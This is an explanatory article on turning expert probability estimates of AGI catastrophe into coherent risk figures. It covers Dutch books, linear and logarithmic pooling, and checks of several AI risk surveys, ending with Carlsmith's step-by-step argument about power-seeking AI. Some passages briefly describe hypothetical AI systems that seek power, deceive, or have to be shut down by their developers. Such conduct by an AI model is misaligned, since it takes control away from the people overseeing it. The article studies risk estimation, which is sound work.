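# Combining Conditional and Unconditional Expert Judgments into Coherent Risk Estimates

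## What makes a set of risk estimates coherent?

When past records are too thin to show how likely a disaster is, analysts often ask a panel of experts for probabilities and combine the answers into one figure. Seismologists, reactor engineers, and pandemic researchers do this. Researchers have also done it for the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Combining the answers is harder than simple averaging when the experts have answered different questions, skipped some of them, or given numbers that contradict each other.

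People who discuss AI risk use the label "P(doom)" for different probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, uses it for the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it for the probability of doom *given* AGI. Someone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive, but would be very dangerous if it did, has a low P(doom) under the first definition and a high one under the second. People also use "doom" for different events, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that the term is ambiguous between AI takeover, human extinction and several other outcomes.

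### A small panel

The five respondents below and their numbers are fictional. A is the event that AGI arrives by 2100, and D is the event that AGI causes a catastrophe by 2100. A dash marks a blank.

| Respondent | P(A) | P(D\|A) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | – |
| R2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| R3 | – | 0.20 | – |
| R4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| R5 | – | – | 0.02 |

P(D) is an unconditional risk, the probability of the harm with no condition assumed. P(D|A), read "the probability of D given A", is a conditional risk, the probability of the harm assuming AGI arrives by 2100. We can represent R2's beliefs as 100 equally likely futures. AGI arrives in 50 of them, and 5 of those 50 end in catastrophe. The conditional risk is therefore 5 out of 50, or 0.10, and the unconditional risk is 5 out of 100, or 0.05.

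The same counting gives the product rule, which says that the probability of two events both happening is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the one:

P(A and D) = P(A) × P(D|A)

A catastrophe either comes with AGI or comes without it, so adding up the two routes gives the law of total probability:

P(D) = P(D|A)P(A) + P(D|not A)P(not A)

For this panel, D is a catastrophe *caused by AGI*, so it cannot happen without AGI. P(D|not A) is therefore zero, the last term drops out, and P(D) = P(A) × P(D|A). If the survey had been about human extinction from any cause, the last term would have to stay, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could cause extinction without AGI.

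### Coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if they could all come from one joint probability distribution. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues adopt this definition in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. A joint distribution lists every way things could turn out, with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. The distribution for the example panel needs only three entries: no AGI, AGI without catastrophe, and AGI with catastrophe.

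R2's answers fit the list 0.50, 0.45, 0.05. R1 left P(D) blank, but R1's other two answers determine the list 0.10, 0.63, 0.27, which commits R1 to a P(D) of 0.27. Both respondents are coherent, though they disagree widely about the risk. Coherence requires only that one person's numbers fit together, so coherent numbers can still be wrong.

No such list exists for R4. The answers for P(A) and P(D|A) imply a probability of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 for AGI with catastrophe, while the answer for P(D) implies 0.10. One can try to make R4's answers coherent by keeping two of them and calculating the third. Keeping P(A) and P(D|A) gives a P(D) of 0.04, and keeping P(A) and P(D) gives a P(D|A) of 0.125. Keeping P(D|A) and P(D) would require a P(A) of 2, which is impossible, so a wrong guess about when AGI arrives cannot be R4's only mistake. This kind of error is easy to spot because the unconditional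 risk can never be larger than the conditional one when D requires A, and R4's is twice as large.

### Why incoherence counts as a mistake

The classic argument is about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed it independently in the late 1920s, and de Finetti (1937) gave "coherent" its technical sense in *La prévision*. The version here follows *The subjective theory*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Donald Gillies.

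Treat each probability as a price. If R4 gives D a probability of 0.10, then R4 regards 10 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if D happens, and will trade at that price in either direction. R4 has to name the price before learning whether the other party wants to buy or to sell, which removes any reason to shade it up or down. A conditional probability is the price of a bet that the parties call off if the condition fails. At a P(D|A) of 0.05, R4 will buy or sell for 5 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if D happens, on the understanding that the seller refunds the 5 cents if AGI never arrives. (Ramsey remarked that people often made bets of this kind in the eighteenth century.)

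An opponent who has seen R4's answers now proposes three trades at R4's own prices. R4 buys a dollar ticket on D for 10 cents, sells a dollar ticket on D given A for 5 cents, and sells for 4 cents a ticket that pays 5 cents if A happens. The 4-cent price follows from R4's P(A) of 0.80. R4's gains and losses, in cents, are as follows:

| Trade | AGI and catastrophe | AGI, no catastrophe | No AGI |
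|---|---|---|---|
| Buy D for 10 | +90 | −10 | −10 |
| Sell D given A for 5 | −95 | +5 | 0 |
| Sell a 5-cent ticket on A for 4 | −1 | −1 | +4 |
| Total | −6 | −6 | −6 |

R4 loses 6 cents per dollar staked on D, whatever happens. R4 buys a ticket on D for 10 cents, and the two sales together amount to selling the same ticket for 4 cents, as the sum of their rows shows. In general, the sure loss equals the gap between P(D) and P(A) × P(D|A). If someone's P(D) is too low, the opponent reverses the trades. Against R2, the same scheme nets exactly zero.

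Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the theorem's converse, that if someone's prices obey the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

Philosophers dispute how much this proves about rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects many objections. R4 could refuse to bet. R4 could also meet a bookmaker who takes the losing side of every trade, in which case incoherence would guarantee R4 a gain. And a person may find each of several bets fair without being willing to take them all at once. For example, someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus home may not want to risk all four.

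These objections count against the idea that incoherence is bad because it costs money. They do much less damage to an interpretation that goes back to Ramsey, in which the sure loss is a symptom of valuing the same thing in two ways. That interpretation is also the one that matters for a survey, since nobody plans to bet against R4. A government office that wanted R4's view of the risk would get 0.10 from one column of the table and 0.04 from multiplying the other two, and it could not tell from the answers which to use.

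### A check that works for any definition of D

Many surveys do not define the catastrophe so narrowly that it requires AGI. P(D|not A) can then be anything from 0 to 1, and the test for R4 has to be looser. Rearranging the law of total probability gives the value that a respondent's three answers imply for it:

P(D|not A) = (P(D) − P(A)P(D|A)) / (1 − P(A))

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the three answers are incoherent under any definition of D. So P(D) must be at least P(A)P(D|A) and at most P(A)P(D|A) + 1 − P(A). Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio (2017), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens*, prove that the coherent values of P(D) are exactly those within these bounds. (Modus ponens is the inference from "A" and "if A then C" to "C".) When P(A) is 1, the formula divides by zero, and P(D) must equal P(D|A).

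R4 passes this check. The implied P(D|not A) is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.20 = 0.30, and any P(D) from 0.04 to 0.24 would also have passed. R4's estimates are incoherent only because D, as this panel defines it, cannot happen without AGI. R4 may have overlooked the words "caused by AGI" and answered about catastrophes in general. The estimates would then be consistent, but they would imply the rather strange view that a catastrophe is six times as likely without AGI (0.30) as with it (0.05). An analyst who sees a result like this would do well to ask the expert about it.

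The check is stricter for respondents who think AGI is more likely, because the permitted range for P(D) is 1 − P(A) wide. For someone who is 99% sure of AGI, that range is one percentage point wide, whereas R2, at 50%, could have given any P(D) from 0.05 to 0.55 and passed. A sceptic about AGI can therefore pass with quite careless answers.

People also round their numbers, and a test that fails everyone who rounds is of little use. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in AI systems, whose forecasts vary slightly each time they are asked, by measuring the degree of incoherence. A set of answers is scored by the profit a trader could guarantee in a hypothetical market that opens at the forecaster's probabilities and adjusts its prices as people trade. A set fails if it scores 0.01 or more, which is about the score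 for giving an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. By the panel's definition of D, R4's three answers score about 0.015 and fail. If R2 had given 0.06 for P(D) instead of 0.05, R2's answers would have scored about 0.0005, which could reasonably be attributed to rounding.

### Three ways to average

Several methods combine many people's probabilities for an event into one. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average. The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes these two as the most popular methods. The median is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the middle two, and isn't affected by how extreme the others are.

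Four of the five respondents estimated P(D|A), at 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.163 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.137, while the median is 0.15. The choice of pool makes only a modest difference here, but it matters more when some answers are close to 0 or 1, because those answers strongly affect the logarithmic pool.

### Three separate problems

None of these pools reliably gives a sensible P(D) when applied to the table as it stands, for reasons that are easy to confuse with one another.

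Some respondents answered different questions. R3 gave a risk of 0.20 conditional on AGI by 2100, while R5 gave an unconditional risk of 0.02. These figures differ tenfold, but they agree if both respondents put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 0.10, since 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Averaging them would give 0.11, which estimates neither the conditional nor the unconditional risk.

Some answers are missing. R1's missing answer can be calculated from the other two, but R3's cannot be recovered. Without P(A), R3's unconditional risk could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. R5's single answer shows only that P(A) and P(D|A) are each at least 0.02. A blank may also be informative. Predd and colleagues point out that experts sometimes abstain because they feel unqualified to judge an event. On that view, abstaining expresses ignorance better than a probability of 0.5 does, and an analyst who replaces the blank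 with a guess loses that information.

Some estimates contradict each other, which is different from experts disagreeing, though a panel can easily have both problems. In Pettigrew's example, one flu expert, Amira, gives a pandemic next year a probability of 0.5 and no pandemic 0.1, while a colleague, Benito, gives 0.2 and 0.6. They disagree, and each is also incoherent because neither pair sums to one. A panel's combined estimates can be incoherent even when every member is coherent. Predd and colleagues describe three judges who assess two events, *p* and *q*, and the chance that both happen, with each judge skipping one of the three questions. Each judge's answers are coherent, but the available answers average 0.10 for *q* and 0.20 for *p* and *q* together. This is impossible, since two events cannot both happen more often than one of them does. The missing answers were enough to cause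 the contradiction. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the coherent approximation principle partly for such cases, and it replaces the panel's numbers with the nearest coherent ones.

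## How incoherent and incomplete are the answers to AI risk surveys?

Surveys rarely ask one person for P(A), P(D|A) and P(D) about the same event, so it is hard to tell how many AI experts would contradict themselves as R4 did. Published results allow some partial checks, and they fail several of them. Many answers are also missing, though most of the blanks in the best-known survey are deliberate.

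### Four questions about very bad outcomes

The research group AI Impacts ran that survey in October 2023 and collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results.

Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third kept the first wording and added "within the next 100 years".

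Nearly everyone also answered a fourth, conditional question. Respondents assumed that there will at some point be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, with extinction as the example of an extremely bad effect.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
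|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Someone could also use AI to design a virus, for example. The second probability should therefore be no higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the gap is unlikely to come from more worried researchers happening to get the second version. If the two wordings drew the same average, random assignment would produce a gap in means this wide less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10%. Perhaps naming a mechanism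 makes the outcome easier to imagine. A similar mistake is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it.

The fourth question raises a more serious doubt. If AI must reach HLMI before it can cause extinction, then each coherent person's risk given HLMI must be at least as high as their unconditional risk, and the same must hold for the group's means. But the conditional mean is 9.0%, while the unconditional means are all above 14%, from largely the same people. Some respondents may think that weaker AI could cause extinction, or that disempowerment would not be extremely bad. Others may have been incoherent. People may also give smaller probabilities when dividing 100% among several outcomes than when estimating just one.

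Extinction from weaker AI does not easily explain why the mean unconditional answer is higher than the conditional one. If one person gives both mean answers, 9.0% conditional on HLMI and 16.2% unconditional, and is 80% sure that HLMI will exist some day, the formula from the previous section implies a 45% risk if HLMI never arrives, five times the risk if it does. Above about 92% confidence in HLMI, the answers are incoherent under any definition. The medians do not show this problem, since the conditional question and two of the three unconditional ones share a median of 5%.

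### Timelines that depend on the wording

Turning a conditional risk into an unconditional one requires a timeline, and the survey contains several that disagree. The combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 50% date for full automation of labor, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, comes 69 years later, in 2116. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time.

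Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents thought about several specific jobs before they gave a date for all occupations, which may have made automation seem harder. Some may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only feasibility.

The survey's questions also differ in their conditions, since only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This makes the 2047 date a conditional forecast, but the survey gives no probability of disruption. If an analyst put that probability at 10% and assumed that a disruption would delay HLMI beyond 2047, the unconditional chance of HLMI by 2047 would be 45% instead of 50%. Without this small correction, the analyst would be multiplying probabilities that rest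 on different assumptions.

The format of the question matters much more. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that HLMI would exist by fixed dates, such as 10 and 20 years away. A coherent person should give the same timeline either way, but the 50% point was 17 years away for the people who named years and 34 for those who named probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the survey team weighted them equally to get the 2047 date.

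Other people's answers can shift far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events. AI researchers' training may make them less suggestible, but nobody has shown that they are immune to these effects.

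The timeline questions also provide a rare count of respondents who contradicted themselves. HLMI within 20 years can't be less likely than HLMI within 10, because the longer period includes the shorter one. But 196 respondents, or 7% of the total, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the period got longer. Seven of them gave probabilities that added up to 100%, which suggests they treated the periods as separate. The survey team deleted the falling answers. The 7% covers only one easily spotted kind of error, so the share of respondents with some incoherent answer is probably higher.

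The team then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three remaining points. This makes every timeline coherent, but it assumes that the probability eventually approaches 100%. Some respondents wrote that a probability would "never" reach a given level, and the team recorded this as 100 million years. That hardly matters for a 2047 forecast, but it would matter for estimating the chance that HLMI never arrives.

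### Deliberate blanks and skipped questions

Only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered the extinction question with the 100-year limit, mainly because the survey software randomly sent most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents to keep the survey short. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even for the most-skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, 90% answered.

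Because questions were assigned at random, the people who answered a question should resemble those who never saw it. Deliberate blanks therefore make an average less precise without biasing it. But they make coherence harder to check. No respondent saw two versions of the extinction question, so there is no way to tell how many would have rated the narrower event as more likely.

People may, however, skip a question for reasons connected to the answer they would have given. AI Impacts tested a pessimistic case in which the least concerned 5% of respondents dropped out early and another 5% skipped their second question about extinction. The medians would still have been 5%. Nonresponse leaves a larger gap, since 85% of the researchers who received an invitation did not take part. The invitation did not mention risk, which limits how much worry about AI could have affected who replied.

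The figures above are all from 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its 2025 FAQ described those results as "coming soon".

Smaller surveys also have optional questions. In February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders at a summit on existential risk gave a year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, but only 48 answered an optional question about the 25% year. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, a high figure from a group that works to prevent those outcomes. The question did not mention AI, so the answers are unconditional estimates of the risk from any cause.

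Nobody asked these leaders for a risk conditional on AGI, but their timelines limit what it could be. They all put the 50% date for AGI at 2045 or earlier, so each gave AGI by 2100 at least an even chance. If someone gave the median risk of 25% and exactly even odds of AGI by 2100, their conditional risk could be anything from 0 to 50%. If they gave the same risk but were 95% sure of AGI by 2100, it would have to be between 21% and 26%. The missing conditional risk is therefore a serious problem unless the person is nearly certain that AGI is coming.

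### Risks under two scenarios

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. Each chose to rate only the risks they felt they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163, and the missing ratings are not missing at random. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. A difference between the ratings of two risks may therefore partly reflect a difference between the groups who rated them.

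The experts estimated each probability under two scenarios. In the first, organisations and governments would continue their existing practices, and in the second, they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average probability of a catastrophe was 21.5% in the first scenario and 12% in the second. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

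Both figures are conditional, and the main report gives no probability for either scenario. If these were the only two futures, the law of total probability would make the unconditional risk a weighted average of the two figures, between 12% and 21.5%. If they were equally likely, it would be about 17%. But governments could do far more than the second scenario assumes, or weaken the rules they already have. If such other futures have a combined probability of 10%, and the risk in them could be anything from 0% to 100%, the range widens to between 11% and 29%.

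Even these limits depend on all the experts having pictured the same two futures. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the descriptions brief and acknowledge that people may have imagined different policies. An average of 12% may therefore combine risks under several conditions with the same name.

The study did not ask for the probability that at least one of the 24 risks leads to catastrophe. In the first scenario, 18 of them had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, but they probably are not. Some even overlap, since a bioweapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Coherence requires only that the chance of at least one catastrophe be no lower than the highest single risk, 21.5%, so it could be anywhere from there to 100%.

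The answer scale also had a gap. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, but the "severe" level stopped at $10 billion in losses and the "catastrophic" level began at $100 billion. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to assign those points to a level that did not cover it.

### Multiplying by an average ratio

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected conditional risks more directly. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), it interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments or similar settings. The interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, named events that would change their minds, and then gave a new probability conditional on each event. On average, an event multiplied the experts' estimated risk by 1.89. This average excludes three events because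 one interviewee gave logically incoherent probabilities for them.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions and chose some for a longer survey. The survey software compared each person's answers and asked for a revision if P(D) was not greater than P(C) × P(D|C), where C is the warning event. The researchers followed up with anyone whose answers were still incoherent. This is sensible, but it means we can learn little from the final answers about how often people's first answers were incoherent.

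The software also tested only one of the two limits. Suppose a forecaster gives the warning event a 90% chance, puts the risk at 5% if it happens, and puts the overall risk at 17%. The software accepts these answers, although they imply a risk of 125% if the event does not happen.

Eleven experts took the longer survey, and each saw a random selection of the questions, so only four to six answered any one of them. McCaslin and colleagues calculated each person's risk ratio, P(D|C)/P(D), averaged the ratios, and multiplied the result by the whole group's average risk of 17%. Averaging the conditional risks directly would have been misleading if, say, the most worried experts happened to get a particular question. One warning event was AI systems preventing many people from voting, using their money or moving freely by 2030. Its average ratio was 1.9, so the group's conditional risk was about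 32%.

The trouble is that a ratio has a ceiling. The probability that C and D both happen cannot exceed the probability of D:

P(C) × ratio × P(D) ≤ P(D), so ratio ≤ 1/P(C)

Conditioning on an event with a 50% chance can at most double the risk, and conditioning on one with a 10% chance can multiply it by at most ten. Each coherent person's answers stay within this limit, but the average ratio of conditional to unconditional risk may exceed the limit calculated from the average probability of the event, P(C).

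This happens in the same study's figures for eight superforecasters. On average, they gave the warning event described above a probability of 16%, which allows a ratio of at most 6.25, but their average ratio was 13.4. Multiplying that ratio by their average extinction risk of 0.25% gives a conditional risk of 3.35%. The probability of both the warning event and extinction would then be 0.54%, more than twice the probability of extinction, and the implied risk without the warning event would be negative.

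One forecaster is responsible for most of this contradiction. They gave the event a 0.5% chance and raised the extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a ratio of 100. Those answers are coherent, because an event that unlikely allows a ratio of up to 200. The other seven forecasters gave the event an average probability of 18% and had an average ratio of about 1. The contradiction comes from combining the first forecaster's ratio with the others' probabilities. A second question, about AI accidentally killing over a million people, has the same problem, with an average probability of 6% and an average ratio of 23.

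The published diagram for the experts does not have this problem, because their average ratios are all below the ceiling. For one event, developers having to shut down a power-seeking AI, the numbers are also nearly consistent. The experts gave it a 54% chance, with a ratio of 1.4 if it happened and 0.6 if it did not, which implies an overall risk of 17.5%, compared with the stated 17%. Rounding could explain the difference. The method worked there because the experts' ratios were modest, but it does not guarantee modest ratios.

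For the superforecasters' diagram, the researchers had seven superforecasters estimate the probability of each of the 16 ways that four warning events could turn out, and the extinction risk in each case. The 16 probabilities had to add up to 100%, and each person saw the overall risk that their answers implied. This rules out contradictions within one person's answers, but it is a lot of work for four events, and the researchers did not ask the busier experts to do it.

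### Data on individuals

The best material for checking individuals' answers comes from another Forecasting Research Institute project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that, among the 22 participants, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptical group at 0.12%.

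The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* dataset records P(D), P(C) and P(D|C) for each person and each warning event, under aliases. The check in the previous section needs these three numbers. In the documentation's example, a skeptic called Eve put the extinction risk at 3%, the chance of certain serious AI-assisted cyberattacks by 2030 at 15%, and the risk given those attacks at 3%. The implied risk without the attacks is (0.03 − 0.15 × 0.03) / 0.85, which is also 3%. Eve's answers are coherent, and they imply that learning whether the attacks had happened would not change Eve's estimate of extinction risk.

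Participants sometimes changed their P(D) during the project, so the same person can have different values in different rows. If Eve had later lowered it to 0.4%, an analyst who combined that figure with the earlier answers about cyberattacks would wrongly conclude that Eve was incoherent, because those answers imply a risk of at least 0.15 × 0.03, or 0.45%. Between the main conditional trees survey and the one with 16 combinations, at least seven months later, two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the meantime, or working through the combinations, may have changed their minds.

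## Can the average conditional risk be multiplied by the average probability of the condition?

If a survey report gives only the average answer to each question, a reader who wants an unconditional risk has to multiply the average P(A) by the average P(D|A). The result is usually wrong, even if every respondent is coherent, because people's answers to the two questions are correlated.

R1, R2 and R4 answered both questions, so the example panel can show the size of the error.

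| Respondent | P(A) | P(D\|A) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| R2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| R4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.733 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the means gives a P(D) of 11%, while averaging the three products gives 12%. Multiplying the medians gives 8%, while the median of the products is 5%. The 8% combines R4's P(A) with R2's P(D|A), and no panelist holds both opinions.

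An analyst could also average the P(D) answers that people gave directly, instead of the products, which gives 5.7%. Only R2, R4 and R5 gave such answers, so this average leaves out R1, the most worried member, and adds R5, who gave the lowest figure. It also includes R4's stated 0.10, although R4's other two answers imply 0.04.

### Where the extra percentage point comes from

Write each respondent's P(A) as the group's mean plus a deviation, ā + u, and their P(D|A) as c̄ + v. The person's product is then

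(ā + u)(c̄ + v) = āc̄ + āv + c̄u + uv

Now average this over the respondents. Deviations from a mean average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish:

mean of the products = product of the means + mean of uv

The mean of uv is the covariance of the two sets of answers. The covariance is positive if people who think AGI is more likely also tend to think it more dangerous, and negative if they tend to think it safer. Multiplying the averages is correct only when the covariance is zero.

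The value of uv is 0.025 for R1, 0.012 for R2 and −0.007 for R4. The average, 0.010, is the missing percentage point. Although R2 is a sceptic, R2 adds to the covariance because both of R2's answers are below average.

If R1 and R2 swapped their answers for P(A), both means and their product of 11% would stay the same, but the mean of the products would fall to 9.3%. The two means therefore don't determine the group's unconditional risk, though the spread of the answers limits it. The absolute value of the covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which is 0.170 × 0.108 = 0.018 here, so P(D) must be between 9.2% and 12.8%. Readers could calculate this range for any survey that published its standard deviations.

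The error can be much larger in a polarised group. Suppose half the respondents are almost certain that AGI will arrive and cause a catastrophe, and the other half put both probabilities near zero. The averages are both about 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%, but the average P(D) is about 50%. If different people answered the two questions, there are no pairs of answers from which to calculate the covariance. (Reactor safety models have a similar problem when several components share an uncertain failure rate.)

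### The group's conditional risk

If the panel's P(D) is 12% and its P(A) is 73.3%, coherence requires a P(D|A) of 0.12 / 0.733, or 16.4%. The average of the three conditional answers is only 15%. The difference arises because the linear pool weights each person's conditional risk by their P(A):

pooled P(D|A) = (sum of each P(A) × P(D|A)) / (sum of each P(A))

R1 gets 41% of the weight, R4 gets 36% and R2 gets 23%.

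This weighting is reasonable if an analyst thinks that one of the three has the right view of the future and that each is equally likely to be that person. If AGI then arrives, R1, who gave it 90%, has done better than R2, who gave it 50%. Bayes' rule therefore shifts weight from R2 to R1, and the average conditional risk becomes 16.4%. An analyst who believes that skill at forecasting AGI is unrelated to skill at judging its dangers may prefer 15%, but can't also report 73.3% and 12%, because the three figures would be inconsistent, like R4's.

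### What each pool preserves

The linear pool gives two different conditional risks, depending on whether the analyst averages before or after assuming that AGI arrives. The logarithmic pool gives the same conditional risk either way. If the analyst pools each person's probabilities for the three outcomes (no AGI, AGI without catastrophe, AGI with catastrophe) with equal weights, using R4's first two answers, the pooled distribution has a P(D|A) of 12.0%. Pooling the three conditional answers directly also gives 12.0%.

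But the logarithmic pool can give two different values for P(D). Pooling the three people's full distributions gives 9.1%, while pooling only their values of P(D), as a yes-or-no question, gives 8.5%. The linear pool gives 12% either way.

These results hold generally. A pool respects marginalization if it gives an event the same probability whether the analyst combines the experts' full distributions or only their probabilities for that event. Linear pools with fixed weights do this. In 1981, Kevin McConway proved that essentially only linear pools do, given at least three possible outcomes and a pool that returns the experts' shared opinion whenever they all agree.

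The logarithmic pool's advantage is external Bayesianity, which means that updating on evidence and pooling give the same result in either order. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), a logarithmic pool has this property if its weights sum to one, and any pool with the property is logarithmic if its value for each outcome depends only on that outcome and on people's probabilities for it. Christian Genest and others proved results of this kind in the 1980s.

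External Bayesianity assumes that everyone updates on the same evidence and agrees on how likely that evidence is under each outcome. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes that external Bayesianity doesn't apply when several sources each have their own data. It would apply to a panel whose members all see AGI arrive, but not to one whose members have each run a different private experiment.

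Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, cite Genest's proof that a pool with both properties must either ignore unanimous agreement or let one person dictate the answer. They use it to show that pooling P(A) and P(D|A) separately runs into the same impossibility. In their example, two people assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to a first event, and 0.4 and 0.8 to a second event if the first happens. Averaging each pair and multiplying the averages gives a 30% chance that both events happen. Starting from the second event instead, and multiplying its average probability by the average probability of the first given the second, gives 33%. Averaging the two people's own probabilities of both events gives 36%.

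The same thing happens with the example panel. Every catastrophe in it requires AGI, so P(A|D) is 1 for every panelist. Multiplying the average P(D) by 1 gives 12%, while multiplying the average P(A) by the average P(D|A) gives 11%. Both calculations use the same beliefs and differ only in the order in which the analyst considers the events.

Statisticians disagree about how much these tests matter. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Dennis Lindley, and Genest with James Zidek, argued that a pooled distribution isn't one person's belief and need not behave like one. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) goes further, arguing that respecting marginalization can waste information. In its example, a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers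 to the second question show that one of them deserves no weight, which their answers about the address alone would not reveal.

Dietrich and List (2013) observe that some events may be basic and others derived from them, so it can make sense to pool judgments about the basic events first and let the results constrain the rest. An analyst might start with AGI's arrival, for example, on the grounds that experts know more about it than about catastrophe. This is a reasonable argument for relying on people's judgments of the parts, but it doesn't remove the covariance.

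If a panel has answered both questions and the aim is an overall P(D), the linear pool seems the better default. The analyst multiplies each person's two answers, averages the products, and divides that average by the average P(A) to get the conditional risk. The logarithmic pool is more attractive if the panel will keep updating on shared evidence and the analyst wants to keep the same weights throughout. But it needs a full distribution from each person, and its P(D) depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. With either pool, all the published figures should come from the same pooled distribution.

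Both pools are vulnerable to strategic answers. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, an externally Bayesian pool that treats experts equally gives some of them a reason to misreport. A simple average has a similar weakness, since R5 could lower it by answering 0 instead of 0.02.

### Chains of several steps

Many arguments about AI risk have more than two steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It considers highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power works. The probability of each step in the argument is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

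| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
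| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the steps' probabilities is 5.1%. For one coherent person, this multiplication is exact and needs no covariance term, because each probability is already conditional on the earlier steps. Dividing the product by the first step's 65% gives a risk of 7.9% if such systems become feasible by 2070.

Carlsmith didn't regard the 5% as precise. Low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. Catastrophes can also happen without every step, so Carlsmith treated the product as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for the other routes. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

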